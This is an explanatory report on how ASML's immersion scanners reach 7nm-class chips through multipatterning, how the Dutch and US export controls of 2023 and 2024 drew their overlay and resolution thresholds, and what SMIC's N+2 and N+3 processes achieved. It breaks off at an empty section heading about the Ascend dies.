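# ASML's immersion scanners, SMIC's 7nm chips and the Dutch export controls

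## How immersion scanners can make 7nm chips

ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Its customers include SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC manufactures chips that other companies design, including the Ascend AI processors of Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. Since September 2023, the Dutch government has required ASML to get a license to export its more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, and a year later it extended the rule to older models.

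Huawei used to buy its most advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, but US sanctions had cut it off by 2020. SMIC was the obvious replacement, but it lacked ASML's best machines, which print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers (nm, millionths of a millimeter). No other company sells comparable machines. Under US pressure, the Dutch government never let ASML ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters report from September 2024. SMIC instead uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners, which print with 193 nm light through a layer of water.

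Immersion scanners can make "7nm" chips with light of that wavelength partly because nothing on such a chip measures 7 nm. The number once tracked a real dimension, but by the late 2010s it had become a commercial name for a generation of processes. Intel renamed a version of its "10nm" process "Intel 7" because it roughly matched what TSMC was selling as 7nm. In the industry's 2021 roadmap, this generation's transistor gates, the electrodes that switch the transistors on and off, are about 20 nm long and repeat every 54 nm. The tightest metal wires repeat every 36 nm, and the fins, thin upright ridges of silicon through which the current flows, repeat every 30 nm. Engineers call this repeat distance the pitch. To make 7nm-class chips, a chipmaker has to produce pitches of roughly 30 to 54 nm.

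### How a scanner exposes a wafer

A scanner is a projector that shrinks its image. Light passes through a mask (or reticle), a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and a lens focuses a reduced copy onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Raaijmakers (2021), reporting a talk by ASML's Bart Paarhuis, describes the sequence inside the machine:

1. The scanner brings the wafer to the right temperature and clamps it to one of two movable tables, or chucks.
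2. A level sensor maps the height of the wafer's surface, which can vary by as much as 1,000 nm. An alignment sensor then finds marks on the wafer, which show where it lies and how much earlier processing has deformed it.
3. The tables change places, and the wafer moves under the lens.
4. Sensors next to the wafer find the exact position and shape of the mask.
5. Mask and wafer move during the exposure, much as in a photocopier, and the lens prints one rectangular field. The wafer then shifts to the next field, and the scan repeats until the fields cover the wafer.

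At 275 wafers an hour, all of this takes about 13 seconds per wafer. Other machines then develop the coating, etch the pattern into the material below and deposit the next film. A chip may have sixty layers, so the wafer returns to a scanner many times. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* puts the number of layers that need EUV at perhaps one or two per chip, and cheaper, older equipment can often print the rest.

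### What the water adds

A dense set of lines on a mask acts as a grating and splits the light into several beams. Finer lines send the beams off at wider angles. The lens has to catch at least two neighboring beams, because the interference between them forms the lines on the wafer, and one beam alone would light the surface evenly. A scanner can therefore resolve finer lines either with a shorter wavelength, which narrows the angle between the beams, or with a lens that has a larger numerical aperture (NA), which catches beams that are further apart. NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers.

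A scanner prints the smallest pitch when its illumination is tilted so that one beam enters the lens at one edge and the neighboring beam enters at the opposite edge. That pitch is the wavelength divided by twice the NA. Half of it, the width of one line, is 0.25 × wavelength / NA. ASML writes the general rule as CD = k1 · λ / NA, where CD is the smallest feature size, λ is the wavelength and k1 is a factor for everything else in the process. The physical lower limit of k1 is 0.25.

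NA equals the sine of the steepest angle at which light reaches the wafer, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever fills the gap under the lens. A sine can't exceed 1 and the index of air is 1, so a dry lens can't have an NA above 1. Filling the gap with water, which has an index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, raises that limit. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* dates the company's development of immersion lithography to 2003 and gives 1.35 as the NA of its highest-resolution DUV machines. A good dry scanner, such as the one described in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1470*, reaches 0.93.

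The Dutch export order of June 2023, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), turns this physics into law. It fixes the factor at 0.25 and gives the result the name "minimum resolvable feature size" (MRF):

- Immersion scanner: 193 × 0.25 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm
- Dry scanner: 193 × 0.25 / 0.93 = 51.9 nm

The order's limit is 45 nm, which a 193 nm machine meets once its NA reaches 1.07. No dry lens can reach that NA, and ASML's immersion lenses easily exceed it. The limit therefore separates immersion scanners from dry ones by a comfortable margin on both sides, but it can't distinguish one immersion scanner from another because they all have essentially the same lens.

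The MRF also slightly overstates how finely the machine can print in production. Doubling 35.7 nm gives a pitch of about 72 nm, the theoretical minimum for a single immersion exposure. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* lists a resolution of 38 nm, or a pitch of 76 nm, with dipole illumination, in which light arrives from two opposite directions and suits lines that all run one way. With a four-direction version, it lists 40 nm, or a pitch of 80 nm. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Lithography* (2011) had already put the limit of single exposure at a half-pitch of 40 nm. The smallest pitch a single exposure can print is too large for the 7nm dimensions above, by a factor of 1.4 for the gates and 2.5 for the fins.

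### Getting below the limit

The limit applies only to lines printed side by side in a single exposure. A chipmaker can expose the same layer more than once, or use the pattern from one exposure as a template for a finer one. Engineers call these methods multipatterning.

The simplest method is litho-etch repetition, in which the chipmaker splits a dense pattern between two masks, each holding every other line. The first exposure prints lines at a pitch of 76 nm, and an etching step fixes them in a hard film on the wafer. The chipmaker then recoats the wafer, returns it to the scanner to print the remaining lines in the gaps, and etches it again, which reduces the pitch to 38 nm. In theory, three masks would give a pitch of about 25 nm and four would give 19 nm. Every pass adds a mask, a coating, an exposure and an etch. Chipmakers used this method at the 20nm and 14nm generations, where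 only a few layers needed it and the added cost was bearable.

The difficulty is aligning the exposures. If the lines are meant to be 19 nm wide with 19 nm gaps, and the second exposure lands 2.5 nm too far to the right, the gaps alternate between 21.5 and 16.5 nm across the chip. The two exposures may also print lines of slightly different widths, and using three or four masks adds more of these errors to control.

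Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids the problem for the lines themselves:

1. The scanner prints temporary "core" lines at a pitch of 76 nm.
2. A deposition machine coats everything with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it standing on the sidewalls of the cores.
4. Another step removes the cores.

Two thin walls, called spacers, now stand where each core line was, and the pitch has dropped to 38 nm. The thickness of the film sets the width of the spacers, and chipmakers can control that thickness better than the position of another exposure. But the spacers form closed loops around the ends of the cores. To turn the loops into wires, the chipmaker has to cut each one in at least two places, which takes at least one more mask and exposure.

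A typical defect of SADP is called pitch walking. With a core pitch of 76 nm and spacers 19 nm thick, the cores should be 19 nm wide to make every gap 19 nm. If the cores are 21 nm wide instead, the space between spacers on adjacent cores shrinks to 17 nm, and the gaps alternate between 21 and 17 nm. A chip can tolerate some of this unevenness, more easily in fins than in wires.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) runs the spacer sequence twice, using the first spacers as cores for the second set. It reduces a 76 nm pitch to 19 nm, well below the fin pitch of a 7nm chip. The cores still need only one fine exposure, but the deposition, etching and removal steps double, and errors in the original cores and the first spacers both affect the final spacing. Cutting the lines is also harder, because a cut misplaced by a few nanometers can cut into the next line, and the chipmaker may need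 several cut masks where the cuts are too close together for one exposure.

Contact holes, the vertical connections between layers, are harder to print than lines. ITRS (2015) listed double patterning for hole pitches between 100 and 72 nm, and triple or quadruple patterning below that. It projected that the tightest contact pitch on logic chips would reach 51 nm in 2017.

An immersion scanner that can expose 6,000 wafers in a day can finish 1,500 a day if each needs four exposures. That is roughly what an early production EUV machine managed with a single exposure per wafer. With two or three exposures per wafer, the immersion scanner was faster. Multipatterning is a bigger burden on the process as a whole. According to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, it can as much as double the total number of exposures in a leading process, with longer development and smaller margins for error.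 Each extra step can also ruin chips. If thirty extra steps each spoiled half a percent of the chips (an invented figure to show how the losses compound), the factory would lose 14% of its output. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, abandoned its own 7nm process in August 2018, citing cost.

No law of optics stops multipatterning at 7nm, though; the first limit is the chipmaker's ability to control errors at a tolerable cost. ITRS's 2011 edition predicted that flash memory would test the limits of optical methods at a half-pitch of 22 nm in 2013, and that non-optical lithography would have to enter production at that point. Four years later, ITRS still listed eightfold patterning with 193 nm light among the possible solutions for half-pitches below 11 nm.

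### Why overlay becomes the limit

Overlay is how accurately a new pattern lines up with one already on the wafer. It mattered even before multipatterning, because if a contact lands partly off its wire, the smaller contact area raises the resistance, and the chip runs slower and uses more power. Paarhuis pointed out, in the talk that Raaijmakers reported, that when one layer is split into several exposures, those exposures must also line up with each other. Even SADP and SAQP, which place their lines without a second exposure, depend on overlay for every cut and contact.

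ASML's standard test of a scanner is dedicated chuck overlay (DCO). The machine prints a 7 × 7 grid of marks in an exposure field, prints another set in a second layer, and uses its alignment sensor to measure how far apart the marks in each pair are. "Dedicated chuck" means that the wafer sits on the same one of the scanner's two tables for both layers, so differences between the tables don't affect the result, and DCO is close to a best case. For the NXT:1980Di, ASML gives a DCO of 1.6 nm or better and a matched-machine overlay, which allows for differences between scanners, of 2.5 nm. On-product overlay, the error on real chips, also includes distortions from the rest of the factory's process.

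At this scale, no part of the machine is perfectly rigid. Raaijmakers describes errors from heat, from vibration as the stages accelerate, and from the pellicle, a foil less than a thousandth of a millimeter thick that keeps dust off the mask. Air pressure bends the foil as the mask moves, which shifts the image by 0.5 to 1 nm. ASML's software now predicts the bending and corrects for most of it. Paarhuis said an operator could raise throughput by cutting back the sensor measurements, but overlay and focus would get worse.

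### The scanner models

ASML has improved its immersion scanners for years without changing the NA. The letters in the model names mark variants. The 1970i in the table is the NXT:1970Ci, and the 1980i is the NXT:1980Di, the original version of that model.

| Model | NA | DCO (nm) | Wafers per hour | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1970i | 1.35 | above 1.5, up to 2.4 | about 250 | by 2015 |
| NXT:1980i | 1.35 | 1.6 or less | 275 | 2015 |
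| NXT:2000i | 1.35 | 1.4 | 275 | 2018 |
| NXT:2050i | 1.35 | 1.0 | 295 | by April 2021 |
| NXT:2100i | 1.35 | 0.9 | – | after April 2021 |

The 1980i's speed and date come from ASML (2015), which announced the first shipment and a 10% gain in throughput. The speed of the previous model, the 1970i, is inferred from that gain. Raaijmakers reported the overlay of the 2000i and the 2050i, and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* gives 0.9 nm for the newest model in the table. The 1970i's overlay is shown as the legal range in the later Dutch rule, which covers a DCO above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) places the 1970i under that rule. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* gives a specification of 2.5 nm for that model, a close relative of the 1970i.

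The 1980i matters most here because its 1.6 nm overlay is just above the 1.50 nm limit the Dutch set in 2023. AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* reported that ASML's generic requirement for a 7nm process is an on-product overlay of 3.5 nm, of which the scanner may contribute up to 2.5 nm. The 1980 series meets that requirement, and the 2000i meets the tighter 5nm requirement of 2.4 nm on the product and 1.9 nm from the scanner. Chipmakers set their own requirements, so these numbers are a guide, but by ASML's figures a chipmaker did not need a 2000i to produce 7nm chips.

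The 1980i may perform better than its specification. In the 2015 announcement, ASML reported that the machine had demonstrated a DCO of 1.2 nm, better than the figure Raaijmakers later gave for the 2000i. The two numbers don't conflict, because every machine has to meet the specification, while a demonstration can be run under good conditions. But they do show that the gap between neighboring models is narrow. ASML also offered to upgrade every 1970Ci in the field to the performance of a 1980Di, so a factory with the older model could get the better overlay without buying a new scanner.

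### TSMC's 7nm process

TSMC had already shown that the method works at commercial scale. It began volume production of its first 7nm process, N7, in April 2018, using immersion scanners and no EUV. It made the fins by SAQP and the metal lines by SADP, with separate masks for the cuts. Its design rules made patterning easier by keeping the cuts far enough apart for a single cut mask and by avoiding the need for multipatterning in the contacts between metal layers.

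TSMC used this process to make Apple's A12 phone processor in 2018, as well as the Kirin 980, which Huawei designed and announced that August. TSMC introduced EUV in a later variant, N7+, which it was shipping in high volume by October 2019. By the second quarter of 2020, shortly before Huawei lost access, 7nm production brought in 36% of TSMC's revenue.

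## From the January 2023 understanding to the January 2024 license revocation

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls on commercial goods, restricted what American toolmakers could sell to Chinese chip factories. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an early 2023 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, BIS set thresholds of 16 nm for logic chips (processors, including the Ascend), 18 nm for working memory and 128 layers for storage memory. BIS then listed eleven types of machine needed only for chips beyond those thresholds, and in effect banned their sale to Chinese-owned factories. Toolmakers could still sell machines that also make older chips, except to factories making chips beyond the thresholds. SMIC's 28nm plants could therefore keep buying general-purpose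 American tools, while its 14nm plants could buy neither those nor the listed machines.

These rules did not stop ASML from selling its Dutch-made immersion scanners, even to SMIC plants that could no longer buy American etching machines. US export law can reach a foreign-made product through the de minimis rule if US parts make up a large enough share of it. The threshold was 25%, and ASML's machines stayed below it, as van Gerven explained in *New US export restrictions sideline Dutch government* (2023).

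Washington wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to close that gap. According to CSIS, Dutch and Japanese companies held more than 99% of the world market for lithography steppers and scanners in 2019. They could also have started building substitutes for the American deposition and etching machines, which multipatterning depends on. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

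### The understanding

Dutch and Japanese officials met Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, in Washington on January 27, 2023. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) cited unnamed sources who said the talks ended in an agreement. Under that agreement, the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling at least some immersion scanners to China, and Japan would set similar limits on ASML's competitor Nikon. One unnamed person confirmed a deal to the Associated Press (Durbin and Madhani, *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*, 2023), but the White House declined to comment. ASML (2023) said only that "steps have been made towards an agreement between governments".

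None of the three governments published a text. Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister, had told reporters that if anything came of the talks, it was "questionable if this will be made very visible". Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because details were still open. CSIS attributed the secrecy to fear of Chinese retaliation. Its sources confirmed that the understanding included limits on advanced lithography and a promise not to replace the American tools.

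CSIS's analysts inferred that the January 2023 understanding most likely restricted immersion scanners but not dry ones. A US government commission on AI had recommended dividing them that way in 2021, to slow Chinese production of 7nm and 5nm chips. The Dutch government instead restricted only some of ASML's immersion scanners.

Japan published its own rule in May 2023, and it took effect on July 23. The rule requires export licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment and does not name China.

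### The letter to parliament

The Dutch government gave its first official account on March 8, 2023, in a letter to parliament from Liesje Schreinemacher, the minister for foreign trade. The letter, published as *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023) ("arms export policy"), listed three goals for controls on chip technology: keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoiding unwanted long-term strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. Officials would weigh each license application against all three.

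The last goal is partly commercial, but EU law lets member states add their own export controls only for reasons of public security or human rights. The order that followed therefore rests on public security.

Schreinemacher also explained why the Netherlands was acting alone. Governments normally agree on such controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that keeps a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The EU automatically copies additions to that list. But the group decides by consensus and Russia is a member, so the minister considered agreement unlikely and announced a national list, which other EU states could adopt.

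The Wassenaar list already covered lithography machines with a minimum resolvable feature size (MRF) of 45 nm or less. But its formula used a factor of 0.35, which gives an immersion scanner an MRF of 50 nm and leaves it off the list. The Dutch kept the limit and lowered the factor to 0.25, which brings an immersion scanner's MRF below 45 nm. Neither version accounts for multipatterning.

The letter described the equipment to be controlled only as the most advanced immersion lithography and deposition tools. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), issued the same day, ASML said it had no exact definition but took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later models, which turned out to be right.

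### What the Dutch order requires

The Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette, published the order on June 30, 2023, and it took effect on September 1. The order requires exporters to get a license from the minister before exporting the listed equipment from the Netherlands. "Export" means taking goods out of the EU's customs territory, so a scanner can go to Germany without this license. The order names no country, so on paper ASML needs a license for Taiwan as much as for China.

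The exporter applies to Dutch customs and names the recipient, the final destination and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of what the buyer will use the machine for. The minister may attach conditions to a license, and Article 5 allows her to revoke it later if the exporter gave false or incomplete information, if the exporter breached the license terms, or if national foreign and security policy requires it. An exporter that has done nothing wrong can therefore still lose a license.

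The order covers more than scanners:

- lithography machines with an MRF of 45 nm or less and a maximum dedicated chuck overlay (DCO) of 1.50 nm or less, along with any that use light shorter than 193 nm;
- pellicles for EUV masks, and the equipment to make them;
- machines that deposit, in atomically thin layers, the metals that set the voltage at which a transistor switches;
- machines that grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium at 685 °C or below;
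- machines that fill gaps narrower than 25 nm between metal lines with insulating material;
- specially designed parts, software and technology for this equipment.

The deposition entries affected a second Dutch company, ASM (Bits&Chips, *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*). Even so, the government expected only 24 applications at the start and 20 a year after that. It estimated that the paperwork would cost all the companies together at most €54,000 a year.

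Officials justified the order by saying that advanced chips could be used in high-end weapon systems and weapons of mass destruction. Three days after the order was published, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. In *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023), the law firm Mayer Brown described the Chinese controls as potentially related to the Dutch order.

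The text does not specify how the minister should decide on a license for a Chinese customer's machine. CSIS had predicted this, noting that the Dutch could adopt a "presumption of denial" without publishing it. ASML's public statements are the best evidence of how the policy worked in practice. The company told China Daily that it had Dutch licenses to keep shipping the NXT:2000i and later models during 2023 (Ma, *ASML to ship advanced chip tools to China till year-end*, 2023). A spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *ASML Says It Can Ship Restricted Chipmaking Gear to China* (2023) that the company expected to get no such licenses for China from January 2024.

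### Why the limit is 1.50 nm

Every ASML immersion scanner meets the resolution criterion, so whether one needs a license depends on the overlay criterion. The overlay limit is 1.5 nm, halfway between ASML's specifications for the NXT:2000i (1.4 nm) and the NXT:1980i (1.6 nm). No document explains the choice, but the limit appears to have been picked to separate the two products rather than derived from what a 7nm process needs.

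The word "maximum" in the order matters too. The 1980i had reached 1.2 nm in a demonstration, well inside the limit, but ASML evidently applied the test to the 1.6 nm it guarantees. ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that the order affected only the NXT:2000i and its successors.

One obvious criticism of the Dutch rule is that a chipmaker doesn't need a 2000i to make 7nm chips. TSMC began volume production of such chips with immersion scanners in April 2018, before AnandTech reported in August that ASML had started shipping the 2000i. The South China Morning Post called the 1980i a workhorse of Chinese factories in both advanced and mature production. A factory that couldn't get a 2000i could order a 1980i and use it on the same layers, probably with less margin for error. According to a Reuters report cited by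 Bits&Chips, the US government wasn't satisfied with the rule either.

Schreinemacher answered that the order was deliberately narrow. She said in the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* that the government wanted to address "the most important vulnerabilities without causing unnecessary disruption" to the world's chip production. Her March letter had called the selection "surgical" and also mentioned fair competition between countries. Her argument has some merit, because many buyers of the 1980i make older chips that no government was trying to stop. The criticism also sets no clear limit on which machines to control. CSIS cites the analyst Dylan Patel's argument that even dry scanners can get below 45 nm with enough multipatterning, but replies that a factory relying on them alone could hardly make advanced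 chips at a competitive cost.

The Dutch government could have required a license for the 1980i and still approved its sale to factories that make older chips, though it would have had to process more applications and judge more individual customers. Setting the limit at 1.50 nm avoided that work, but it also left the machine available to SMIC's most advanced plants.

### The US rule of October 2023

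The United States brought the 1980i under its own export controls. On October 17, 2023, seven weeks after Huawei released a phone with a 7nm chip from SMIC, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) replaced the 2022 equipment rules. It divides immersion scanners into two bands by DCO. The first covers scanners with a DCO of 1.50 nm or less, as in the Dutch order. The second covers those above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, including the 1980i and the older NXT:1970i.

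For the second band, BIS lowered the de minimis threshold from 25% to zero. Any US content at all now brings a foreign-made scanner under US law, if two further conditions hold:

1. The buyer will use the machine to develop or produce "advanced-node" chips, which for logic means 16/14 nm or below, or transistors that are not flat.
2. The country from which the machine is first exported does not have it on its own control list.

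Suppose US parts make up 10% of a 1980i (an invented figure). Under the old threshold, ASML could ship the scanner from the Netherlands to any factory in China without a US license. Once the rule took effect on November 17, 2023, ASML needed a US license to ship it to a 7nm production line, but not to a buyer that made only 28nm chips. Until that date, ASML could sell a 1980i for 7nm production without a license from either the US or the Dutch government.

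van Gerven attributed the change to the foreign direct product rule, but that is a separate instrument. It covers goods made with US technology even when they contain no US parts, whereas BIS's new paragraph on scanners works through the parts. Companies had warned BIS after the 2022 rules that foreign toolmakers would redesign their products to avoid US components. A threshold of zero makes that much harder, since ASML would have to remove every one, including the lasers from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego.

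The first condition made the US rule more precise than the Dutch order, because it depends on what the factory makes as well as on the machine. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told analysts that the 1980i was now "off limits" for "a handful of fabs" (chip factories), which he did not name. He said the vast majority of Chinese customers could still buy it without a license, according to Export Compliance Daily's *ASML Says New US Chip Controls Will Affect More of Its Equipment* (2023). The US rule is harder to enforce than one based only on the machine's specifications, because a factory can change what it makes after the machine arrives.

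Under the second condition, the Dutch could take back control by putting the second band on their own list. The US claim would then lapse, and BIS explained that it would have no need for additional controls. The Dutch government added the band in September 2024. In the meantime, the US government decided on some sales of Dutch machines that Dutch law did not restrict, which van Gerven described in a headline as Washington sidelining The Hague.

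### The revoked license

ASML's better scanners were still going to China under the Dutch licenses for 2023, and Chinese chipmakers were buying what they could before the year ended. On January 1, 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of a license to ship the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in 2023. According to the company's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), the decision affected "a small number of customers in China" and would not materially change its 2023 results. ASML didn't name the customers, say how many machines were affected or give a reason for the revocation.

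A Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson told Reuters only that the ministry reviews license requests case by case, as Sterling reported in *ASML shares dip after Netherlands revokes licence for some China exports* (2024). Neither ASML nor the ministry said which ground of Article 5 the minister had used. Foreign and security policy is the only one of the three that fits, unless ASML had broken its license terms or supplied bad information, which nobody suggested.

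Bloomberg's *US Pressured Netherlands to Block China-Bound Chip Machinery* (2024) relies on unnamed sources for its account of American pressure. They said that Sullivan called the Dutch government about the shipments in late 2023, and that Dutch officials told the Americans to contact ASML directly. According to the sources, US officials then asked the company to halt some scheduled deliveries immediately, and ASML canceled a limited number. The White House and the Dutch ministry declined to comment. ASML mentioned recent discussions with the US government, but only about the scope of the October rule.

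Bloomberg's sources said Washington had asked ASML to stop the shipments, while ASML reported that the Dutch government had revoked a license. Both accounts can be true. The zero threshold in the October rule applied only to the second band, and the 2050i and 2100i belong to the first. If their US content was below 25%, as van Gerven's account implies, Washington could ask ASML to stop but could not use the de minimis rule to compel it, whereas the Dutch minister had the power to do so. Neither account gives dates, so it is unclear whether ASML canceled the shipments before the revocation or because of it.

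The revocation stopped only the last deliveries of 2023. The machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, according to DutchNews.nl's *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence*. The Dutch order does not contain the "formal ban" from January 1 that the article describes. The licenses for 2023 had run out, and ASML had already told its Chinese customers not to expect new ones.

At a press conference on January 2, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin accused the United States of "hegemonic and bullying practices" and of coercing other countries into a technological blockade. He urged the Dutch to "respect the spirit of contract" but announced no countermeasure (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on January 2, 2024*, 2024). Nine days later, commerce ministry spokesperson Shu Jueting repeated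 the appeal to the Dutch and accused the US of having "bluntly intervened in normal trade between enterprises in other countries" (Xinhua, *China slams US interference in lithography machine exports to China*, 2024).

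## What SMIC has made with the machines, 2021 to 2026

Chinese chipmakers bought heavily from ASML while the controls were taking shape. ASML reported that China's share of its system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and reached 49% in each of the first two quarters of 2024. Tom's Hardware gives 33% for 2025 and about 14% for the second quarter of 2026.

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected sales data from ASML and four other large toolmakers for its report *Selling the Forges of the Future*. It found that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China also took more than half of the immersion scanners ASML sold in 2024. ASML installs roughly 130 of them in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware, so about 65 or more probably went to China in 2024.

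Part of this was stockpiling. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Dutch and Japanese controls often follow American ones by six months or more, which gives Chinese companies time to order years' worth of equipment. ASML's sales fit that account, since they peaked between the first Dutch order and its extension in September 2024. But China was also building many factories for older chips, which need the same scanners, so the sales figures don't show how much of the buying was stockpiling.

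### SMIC's scanners

SMIC doesn't publish a list of its machines. The head of ASML's China business told TMTPost (2023) that China had almost 1,400 ASML machines, but that number covers every type, including dry scanners for much older chips. A report that ASML would install 600 DUV machines in China by 2025 was a mistranslation. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) explains in a correction that 600 a year was ASML's target for its worldwide production capacity.

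The best available count of SMIC's own scanners is hearsay. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, also from SemiAnalysis, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote that they had heard SMIC owned "well over 30" advanced ASML immersion scanners and that its first 7nm factory would have 15 by mid-2024. SMIC had more on order, so the total is probably higher now.

SMIC was believed to have used the NXT:1980i and its later variants, the Di, Ei and Fi. The evidence is indirect. SMIC could still import these models at the time, and TSMC had used the 1980i to make its own 7nm chips. Two years later, SemiAnalysis reported that ASML could still ship 1980-series machines to some SMIC sites. SMIC may also have newer scanners, because ASML shipped the NXT:2000i and later models to Chinese customers under Dutch licenses in 2023 without naming the buyers.

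ASML rates the 1980Fi at 330 wafers an hour, each receiving one exposure. In 2023, Patel and colleagues halved that to allow for slower models and longer exposures, and assumed that each finished wafer needs 60 passes through an immersion scanner. At 165 exposures an hour, 15 scanners running nonstop make about 1.8 million exposures in a 30-day month, enough for 30,000 wafers. Ignoring downtime makes this estimate too high, but assuming that all 60 passes need such a good machine, when only about 40 do, makes it too low, and the two errors roughly cancel out.

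### From a mining chip to a phone processor

SMIC's first known 7nm-class product was a bitcoin-mining processor, which the company MinerVa was selling by 2021. Analysts took one apart in mid-2022 and found structures that closely resembled those of TSMC's N7. The chip used SMIC's N+1 process, its first generation beyond 14nm. *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) says that SemiAnalysis reported N+1 shipments at about that time.

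The discovery showed that SMIC could print 7nm-class features, but not that it could make a phone processor. A mining chip is small, repeats one simple circuit many times and needs very little on-chip memory, which is among the hardest parts of a chip to make on a new generation of process technology.

Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro in August 2023. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to analyze them, examined the phone's Kirin 9000S processor and found that it was made with SMIC's second-generation 7nm process, N+2. According to TechInsights' *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, 7nm production without EUV takes longer and probably yields fewer working chips.

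SMIC's N+2 process can be compared with Samsung's nominal 4nm process because both were used to make the same processor core, the A510, designed by the British company Arm. Huawei licensed the core for its N+2 chip, and Qualcomm used it in a 2022 phone chip made by Samsung. Because the cores are identical, most of the difference in design is removed. In 2023 Patel and colleagues found that their speed and power consumption were about the same. They attributed part of the result to problems with Samsung's process, so it doesn't show that N+2 matches a good 4nm process.

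### What the Kirin 9030 measurements show

Huawei stayed with N+2 for its next two phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020. It then moved to N+3 for the Kirin 9030, which powers the Mate 80 phones. For their 2026 report, Ahmad and Wagner sliced through a Kirin 9030 and measured its structures under an electron microscope. They did the same to a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved version of its 7nm process.

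| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (nm) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Height of a standard cell (nm) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Pitch of the lowest metal layer, M0 (nm) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Pitch of the next layer, M1 (nm) | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Transistors per mm² (millions) | – | 113.4 | 107.7 |

A standard cell is a small block of transistors that designers repeat to build logic. The N+2 pitches and the N6 M1 pitch in the table are calculated from the percentage reductions that Ahmad and Wagner report.

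SMIC can't have made the wires at a 32.5 nm pitch by double patterning. Double patterning halves the printed pitch, so the 72 nm minimum for a single immersion exposure gives 36 nm, and the 1980i's practical limit of 76 nm gives 38 nm, the pitch of SMIC's M1 layer. Quadruple patterning divides the printed pitch by four, so it needs lines at a 130 nm pitch, which any immersion scanner can print easily.

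Three separate masks with lines 97.5 nm apart would also fit the arithmetic. Ahmad and Wagner infer self-aligned quadruple patterning because the wire widths vary between 21.5 and 24 nm, as they would after two rounds of spacers. They reach the same conclusion for the fins, which sit on a grid of about 32 nm, a quarter of a 128 nm printed pitch. The cross-sections can't show what wavelength SMIC used, so the case that it worked without EUV also depends on ASML never having shipped an EUV machine to China.

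SMIC's 32.5 nm pitch is tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which use the much newer 18A process. But this lowest layer holds only short wires inside each cell, and 18A can space them further apart because it delivers power from the back of the wafer. N+3's transistor density is 38% lower than that of 18A's densest cells. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* likewise found it well short of commercial 5nm processes.

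SMIC matched N6's density with finer wires and several other space-saving measures. It uses only two fins per transistor, which saves area but limits the current. It also places the contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, where N6 places it to one side. These choices leave less room for error, and the narrow M0 trenches already taper visibly toward the bottom.

Efficiency is a bigger weakness. Apple's low-power core runs 20% faster than the Kirin 9030's fastest core on integer work, while using 1 watt to the Kirin core's 4.5. The comparison overstates how much SMIC's process is to blame, because Apple has better core designs and uses newer generations of TSMC's process. Still, two of the Kirin's three types of core couldn't hold their rated top speed in testing, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute to limits on heat, power or stability. The phone performs about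 as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier.

In 2023, Patel and colleagues predicted that SMIC would produce a "true 5nm" chip in 2025 or 2026, with more than 130 million transistors per square millimeter. N+3 arrived on that schedule, but it was at least 13% less dense than predicted.

### Who made the Ascend dies

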